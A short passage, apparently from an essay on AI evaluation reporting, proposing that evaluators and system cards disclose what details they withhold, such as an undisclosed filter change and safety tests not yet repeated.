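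Some details will have to remain secret, but a report can disclose their omission. Under the rollout-card standard, evaluators list what they left out and why, and state whether the published record is complete, redacted or open only to approved readers. A system card could include similar disclosures for builds: "The filter changed on 3 November. The developer is withholding the details for security reasons and has not yet repeated the safety tests."
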